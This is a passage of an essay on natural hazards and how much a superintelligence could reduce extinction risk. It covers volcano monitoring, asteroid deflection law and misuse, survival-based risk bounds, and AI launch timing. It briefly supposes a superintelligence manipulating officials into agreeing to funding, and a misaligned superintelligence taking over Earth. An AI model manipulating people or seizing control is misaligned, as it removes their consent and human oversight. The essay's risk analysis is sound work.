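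Cassidy and Mani called for better records of past eruptions, more monitoring, a dedicated satellite, public education, and research into removing volcanic haze and manipulating magma. They later founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. In his post *Introducing*, Cassidy says it has raised over £92,000, run a pilot education programme in Indonesia and contributed to a United Nations report. It was seeking £85,400 for its 2026 plans. In 2013, Open Philanthropy knew of no major organisation explicitly working on the humanitarian risk, so the charity is an improvement, but it is tiny relative to the problem.

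In July 2025, more than 100 experts met in Geneva to discuss how to include volcanoes in the United Nations' early warning plans. Their summary, the University of Geneva's *Workshop on Advancing Volcanic Hazards in Early Warnings for All* (2025), notes that no UN treaty agency coordinates work on volcanic hazards, which makes common standards harder to negotiate than for weather.

### Volcanoes that nobody is watching

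Fewer than half of the world's active volcanoes are monitored, according to Live Science's *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis*. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of that data reached the global database of volcanic unrest. The database therefore gives researchers, or an AI, seismic data on about 9% of eruptions since 1950.

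Watching only the volcanoes that have erupted recently would not be enough. Cassidy reports that about 75% of eruptions two steps below Tambora's on the explosivity scale, and 90% of those one step below, followed at least a century of quiet. Geologists have found the source of only a handful of the 97 largest known eruptions of the past 60,000 years.

Rich countries have these gaps too. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025) counts 57 American volcanoes that pose a high or very high threat. The US Geological Survey chose 34 of them for better monitoring and estimated the cost at $55 million. Congress authorised that amount for 2019 to 2023 but never provided all of it. The agency has improved some networks, including those in Alaska and on Mount Rainier, but warns that some or all of the 34 could remain under-monitored without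 enough money. The House of Representatives has since passed *H.R. 3176*, which would renew the authorisation through 2029, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion near an asteroid's surface is the most powerful way to deflect it, but it is illegal for most of the countries that could attempt it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them anywhere in space. China and France never joined the first treaty but belong to the second. A device that flew straight from the ground to an asteroid might comply with the 1967 treaty, though lawyers could dispute this.

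Sagan and Ostro presumed that governments would relax these rules to save civilisation. Governments probably would if a large asteroid were certain to hit. The UN Security Council might authorise a launch, although any of its five permanent members could veto it, and a country can leave the 1963 treaty with three months' notice. The treaties are a bigger obstacle to testing, because engineers can't try a nuclear deflection on a harmless asteroid as they did with DART. The first nuclear deflection might therefore be attempted on an asteroid that is heading for Earth.

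### The deflection dilemma

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Sagan and Ostro thought this made early development of deflection technology more dangerous than the asteroids.

Creating an impact usually takes a stronger push than preventing one, because most asteroids miss by a wide margin. One that would pass at the Moon's distance has to move about 60 Earth radii to hit. But the number of asteroids that pass within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so an attacker who can push ten times harder has about a hundred times as many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. They thought an attacker with a nearly complete catalogue might need only a few years to find a suitable asteroid and divert it into the Earth.

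They estimated that a civilisation-disrupting impact happens naturally about once in 500,000 years. Even if deflection prevented every one, developing it early would make people safer only if the yearly chance of misuse stayed below 1 in 500,000. They doubted that anyone could guarantee this and recommended searching for asteroids but waiting to build deflectors until astronomers found a real threat, probably decades before impact. The success of the search has strengthened their argument, because the remaining natural risk from large asteroids is now much smaller.

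Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes this concern. An asteroid does make a poor weapon for a government with ordinary war aims. It takes years to arrive, other countries can track it and perhaps push it back, and a small aiming error could send it to the wrong continent. A country with enough nuclear devices to move a large asteroid could already destroy its enemies directly. This doesn't fully answer Sagan and Ostro, who also worried about people who wanted to kill indiscriminately.

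The dilemma is much weaker for small impactor spacecraft like DART, which can shift a 140-metre asteroid but barely affect one large enough to threaten civilisation, so developing those first seems reasonable. It is harder to justify waiting to develop a defence against long-period comets, which may give only months of warning. Sagan and Ostro accepted that such comets were an exception but thought a defence against them was unaffordable and would bring even worse risks.

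### Who pays if the asteroid hits somewhere else?

A deflection that falls short can move the impact from one country to another. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the centre of the Earth's disc, and planners send just enough spacecraft to make it miss if β is 3. If β turns out to be 2.1, the asteroid gets only 70% of the planned push. Ignoring the Earth's gravity and rotation, it would still hit, about 5,000 kilometres from the original impact point.

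An attempt to deflect an asteroid could move the impact to a place that would have been safe if nobody had acted. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. But the convention covers spacecraft and their parts, and it is unclear whether a country that moved an asteroid would owe anything for the asteroid's damage. A government might therefore hesitate to launch a deflection mission, and countries along the possible impact path might try to stop it.

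A larger safety margin would reduce the problem but would require more rockets. Governments could also agree on compensation before astronomers find a threatening asteroid. That should be easier than agreeing afterwards, because no country would yet know whether it was the one at risk.

### Consent to changing a volcano

Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani raise ethical questions about volcano geoengineering. The people who live near a volcano would bear most of the risk of an intervention, while much of the benefit from preventing a huge eruption would go to people far away or not yet born. Some volcanoes are also sacred to the people who live around them.

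Cooling Yellowstone shows how large the conflict between generations could be. If Yellowstone erupts on average once every 600,000 years, the chance of a natural eruption during the 50,000 years of the JPL plan is about 8%. Drilling that had a 1% chance of setting off an eruption early on might still be worthwhile over the whole period, but it would raise the risk to people alive in the plan's first century from about 0.02% to about 1%.

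It might also be impossible to establish who was responsible for an eruption. In 2006 mud began to erupt near a gas well in East Java and eventually drove tens of thousands of people from their homes. Scientists still disagree about whether the drilling or a distant earthquake caused the eruption. If a volcano erupted after engineers had drilled into it, a similar dispute could follow on a much larger scale.

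These are good reasons for caution about drilling, but weaker reasons to avoid research. Cassidy thinks the most fruitful topic might be removing volcanic haze from the stratosphere without disturbing the volcano. Even that would change the weather in countries that might not have agreed to it.

### Would superior intelligence help?

The two asteroid searches suggest that lower costs would help a lot. NASA nearly met its deadline when the search cost $4 million a year. The search that needs NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion telescope, will finish almost twenty years late if the telescope launches in 2027 and takes the planned 12 years. If a superintelligence could design an equally good telescope for a tenth of the price, NASA and Congress would have much less reason to argue over funding.

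Better forecasts could also draw attention to a threat. Observatories around the world tracked 2024 YR4 within weeks because it had a name, a date and a 3% chance of hitting. A superintelligence might make specific forecasts for more of the dangers we now know only as statistics, though this will be harder for volcanoes without more instruments. It could also draft a compensation agreement for asteroid deflection, or help countries watch for secret attempts to move an asteroid. If it could build deflectors very quickly, it would be safer to follow Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait.

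Monitoring those 34 American volcanoes didn't require a better plan, however. The Geological Survey already had a plan and a cost estimate, and Congress had approved both. NASA's planetary defence request is about 0.004% of American federal spending, so the country could easily afford much more. A superintelligence that obeys the law can't vote for the money. It might be extremely persuasive, but officials who were manipulated into agreeing wouldn't really have consented.

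Greater intelligence would probably help asteroid detection more than volcano monitoring or food sharing. One willing government, or even a rich donor, could pay for a cheap telescope that protected everyone. Cheap seismometers would still need permission and upkeep in dozens of countries, and a food-sharing plan would work only if exporters kept to it during a famine.

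## How much would ending natural catastrophes reduce the total risk?

Governments spend little on natural hazards partly because the danger in any one year is small. That small danger also limits how much safety a superintelligence could add by removing it, and how much risk would be worth taking to build one sooner.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival imply

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. The natural risk per century has therefore almost certainly been well below 1%.

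Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If extinction has a constant chance μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A species therefore has a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years if μ is 1 in 87,000, and a one-in-a-million chance if μ is 1 in 14,000. The three researchers conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

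These are upper limits on the risk, which could be far lower. Unlike a list of known hazards, they cover natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet. But they hold only if the risk has stayed the same or fallen over human history.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

Only a species that has survived can look back at its record. If a thousand humanlike species had arisen on different planets and 999 had died out, the historians of the remaining one would still find that their species had always survived. They might wrongly conclude that it had never been in much danger.

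To see how badly this could mislead them, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that early humans needed some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past. In the simplest version, the step is equally likely to happen in any year. Suppose it would take a million years on average, while natural hazards typically wipe out a species within 1,000 years. Most species would die out before taking the step. The few that took it would have done so quickly and would typically have only about 1,000 years to look back on, so a long record would still be evidence of low risk. However slow the step is, the limits rise by less than a factor of two.

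The argument fails if the step always takes a fixed time, such as 195,000 years. Every species able to ask the question would then have a long record of survival, even if nearly all the others had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If hazards wiped out a species every 10,000 years on average, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than 1 in 200 million. Anyone who accepts such luck should also accept that science might, with similar luck, have developed much earlier. The timing seems to vary, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

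Extinction rates among other mammals provide a partial check. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for any one species. That is well below both limits based on 200,000 years, though slightly above the strictest limit overall.

### Ord's estimates for each hazard

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century. The table lists his estimates beside the frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected.

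| Hazard | Average time between events | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 500,000 years (over 1 km); 6 million years (over 5 km) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 170 million years (gamma-ray burst); 100 million years (supernova) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risks | | 1 in 10,000 |
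| All risks, including human-made ones | | 1 in 6 |

Ord meant these figures to show only the right order of magnitude, and he gave no separate figure for geomagnetic reversals. His estimate for asteroids is low partly because surveys have found nearly all the large ones.

The two frequencies for super-eruptions come from different studies of eruptions larger than 1,000 cubic kilometres and differ by a factor of 65. The higher frequency gives a 1 in 170 chance of an eruption per century, so Ord's estimate would require about one in 60 eruptions to end civilisation for good. Humans would already have lived through roughly twelve such eruptions, which rules out a very high death toll from each but not a one-in-60 chance of ending civilisation. The lower frequency gives a 1 in 11,000 chance per century, which would make Ord's estimate too high even if every super-eruption ended civilisation.

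Ord's update, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), reviews climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and does not revise these numbers. If McGraw and colleagues are right that cooling probably peaks at around 1.5 °C however large the eruption, the volcanic estimate should be lower.

Supervolcanoes dominate the total risk from these hazards. *#72*, an interview with Ord (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), puts the estimated risk from supervolcanoes at 100 times that from asteroids and comets combined. A perfect asteroid defence would remove only about 1% of the natural risk. Preventing eruptions would remove far more but is also far harder.

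Removing every natural risk would reduce Ord's total by only about 0.06%. He thinks the prospect of war between great powers adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century, over a hundred times his figure for all natural causes.

### Catastrophes that stop short of extinction

Human extinction is extremely hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

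*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) argues that humanity's long record of survival tells us little about the risk of catastrophes short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilisation. The hazards have probably changed little, but people now depend on power grids and trade that hunter-gatherers did not have.

Baum estimates the yearly probability of an event that has never happened in n years as about 1/(3n). For human extinction, 200,000 years gives about 2 in a million per year. For the collapse of civilisation in any form, about 10,000 years gives roughly 1 in 300 per century. For the collapse of industrial civilisation, 200 years gives about 15% per century. This last figure is high because 200 years is far too short a record to show that collapse is unlikely, and it is not evidence that collapse is likely.

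How much a collapse short of extinction matters depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think survivors very probably would, while Baum is less sure. If a collapse did a tenth as much lasting harm as extinction but was 100 times as likely, it would add ten times as much to the expected loss as extinction would.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse. They point out that if a risk rises to more than twice their limit because of such conditions, most of it must come from those conditions. A superintelligence might be able to reduce that part of the risk by changing how the world stores and shares food, even if it could not cool a volcano.

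### What ten years of speed would be worth

Suppose a superintelligence would remove all natural extinction risk, and its builders could finish it ten years sooner by hurrying. Ord estimates this risk at one in a million per year, so hurrying would avert a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction.

If hurrying raised the risk from the AI itself by more than 1 in 100,000, it would do more harm than good. Ord thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that they will lose control of their future. Raising that 20% to 20.001% would cancel the benefit. The table repeats the calculation with higher and lower natural risks.

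| Assumption about natural extinction | Yearly risk | Extinction risk averted in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probable limit from the survival of *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Probable limit from the survival of modern humans | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Near-certain limit from the survival of modern humans | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
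| Every super-eruption is fatal, lower frequency | 1 in 1,100,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Every super-eruption is fatal, higher frequency | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

Even the largest figure, 1 in 1,400, is only 0.07%. Nobody can measure the danger from an AI project accurately enough to be sure that cutting preparation by ten years would add less risk than that.

The time a superintelligence would need to build its defences doesn't change the result much. If making supervolcanoes safe took 200 years, starting ten years sooner would mean finishing ten years sooner, so people would still spend ten fewer years exposed to the full risk, although the benefit would come later. The calculation would have to exclude hazards that a superintelligence could never remove, perhaps including some gamma-ray bursts.

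The gain looks larger if we count lives instead of extinctions. Suppose a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years on average and kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Preventing such eruptions for ten years, or keeping everyone fed through them, would save about 470,000 lives on average. Hurrying would cancel that gain if it added a 1 in 17,000 chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion people. That increase in risk is about six times the one that would cancel the gain under Ord's extinction estimate, but it is still tiny.

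Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, so the 470,000 lives saved in a decade equal less than three days of those deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today may therefore have a strong reason to hurry, but almost entirely because of medicine. That reason is weaker for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas humanity would probably recover from most eruptions.

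### The time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. In their view, people have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom or tools to control it. If humanity survives the next few centuries, they expect the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there.

The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much depends on that fall. Let each century of human existence have value v, and let r be the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

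v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, the future is worth only four centuries at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk alone by some fraction is worth that fraction of a century, whatever the risk is, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, the same as halving a 2% risk. If the danger never passes, people who escape extinction this century will probably not escape for long.

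A short time of perils changes the result. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human existence. If the high risk lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

Natural hazards would matter more than they do today if people eliminated every human-made risk. Ord's estimated natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would remain, and humanity could expect to last about a million years. Cutting that risk to a tenth would extend this to ten million years. The benefit would be enormous, but people would have to survive the time of perils to enjoy it, and a delay of a few decades would reduce its value very little.

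Thorstad objects that hardly anyone has explained why the risk should fall. Weapons and engineered diseases have become more dangerous as technology has advanced, so one might expect further advances to increase the risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't say how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Thorstad points out that this would do little to reduce the total risk if most of it is human-made. For example, a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

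Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI will end the time of perils, because it raises too many separate questions for one paper. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, breaks the argument into 18 premises. For example, aligned AI must be powerful enough to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. Bernard warns that a shortage of resources, or the complexity of the risks, might prevent this. He thinks it is reasonable to assign the whole story a low probability, possibly under 1%. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 0.6%. That figure is probably too low, because many of the premises are positively correlated and Bernard doubts that all of them are necessary.

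### Aschenbrenner and Trammell's reply

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect the fall. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk can therefore rise at first and then fall towards zero, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

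They also argue that faster progress can reduce the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk is then the sum, over every level, of the risk at that level multiplied by the time spent there:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the yearly risk at level A and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Moving faster through a dangerous level means spending less time in it. Stopping at any level with some risk makes a catastrophe inevitable eventually. If the world went back to 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

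In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, existential risk has reached 0.1% per year and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Skipping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is about 700 times the gain from avoiding ten years of natural risk at Ord's estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural hazards out of their model and note that including them would only strengthen the case for growth.

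Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption was the source of the danger. He thinks the danger comes mainly from technology, and doubts that governments will spend close to the right amount on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model answers the first criticism, because in it technology raises the risk directly. They accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result.

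Such failures are easy to imagine. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier version, argued that rich countries might still build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that nobody may ever pay for the safety measures if an advanced AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises that growth is raising the risk.

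The model is weakest on superintelligence itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If experiments are more dangerous when rushed, as they might well be with AI, faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. They add in a later version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate of growth is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, meaning risk that remains when development stops. Natural hazards guarantee some state risk, since a civilisation that stopped developing for ever would eventually meet an eruption or impact it couldn't survive, but that risk is far too small to justify much hurry.

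### Natural hazards as a test of superintelligence

Bostrom's case for building a superintelligence barely depends on natural hazards. In his 2026 paper, he expects other powerful technologies to increase the risk if superintelligence isn't built, so he wants it mainly to reduce human-made dangers.

A simple model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, shows how little natural hazards affect the best launch date. Each year of waiting makes the AI safer but exposes people to another year of background risk. The best time to launch is when the proportional gain in the chance of success from another year of safety work falls to the level of that risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and safety work cuts that chance by a tenth every year.

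| Background risk that a successful launch would remove | Yearly risk | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, on Ord's estimate | 0.0001% | About 95 years |
| Extinction from human causes other than AI, on Ord's estimates | About 0.08% | About 30 years |
| Ordinary death, for people alive today | About 2.5% | Less than a year |

If natural hazards were the only danger a superintelligence could reduce, it would be reasonable to delay launching one for almost a century for the sake of safety. Anyone arguing for a much earlier launch has to appeal to human-made dangers, or to the people alive today who would die during the wait.

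The four natural hazards are still a useful test of what intelligence can do against physical limits, because nobody is trying to make them worse and scientists can calculate much of the energy and time involved. But the test is a poor measure of how much a superintelligence would help humanity survive overall. A superintelligence that could do nothing about natural hazards might still address the other risks, which make up more than 99.9% of the total on Ord's figures. It might also be able to stop every asteroid and eruption but fail against an engineered pandemic, whose makers could change the disease in response to each new defence.
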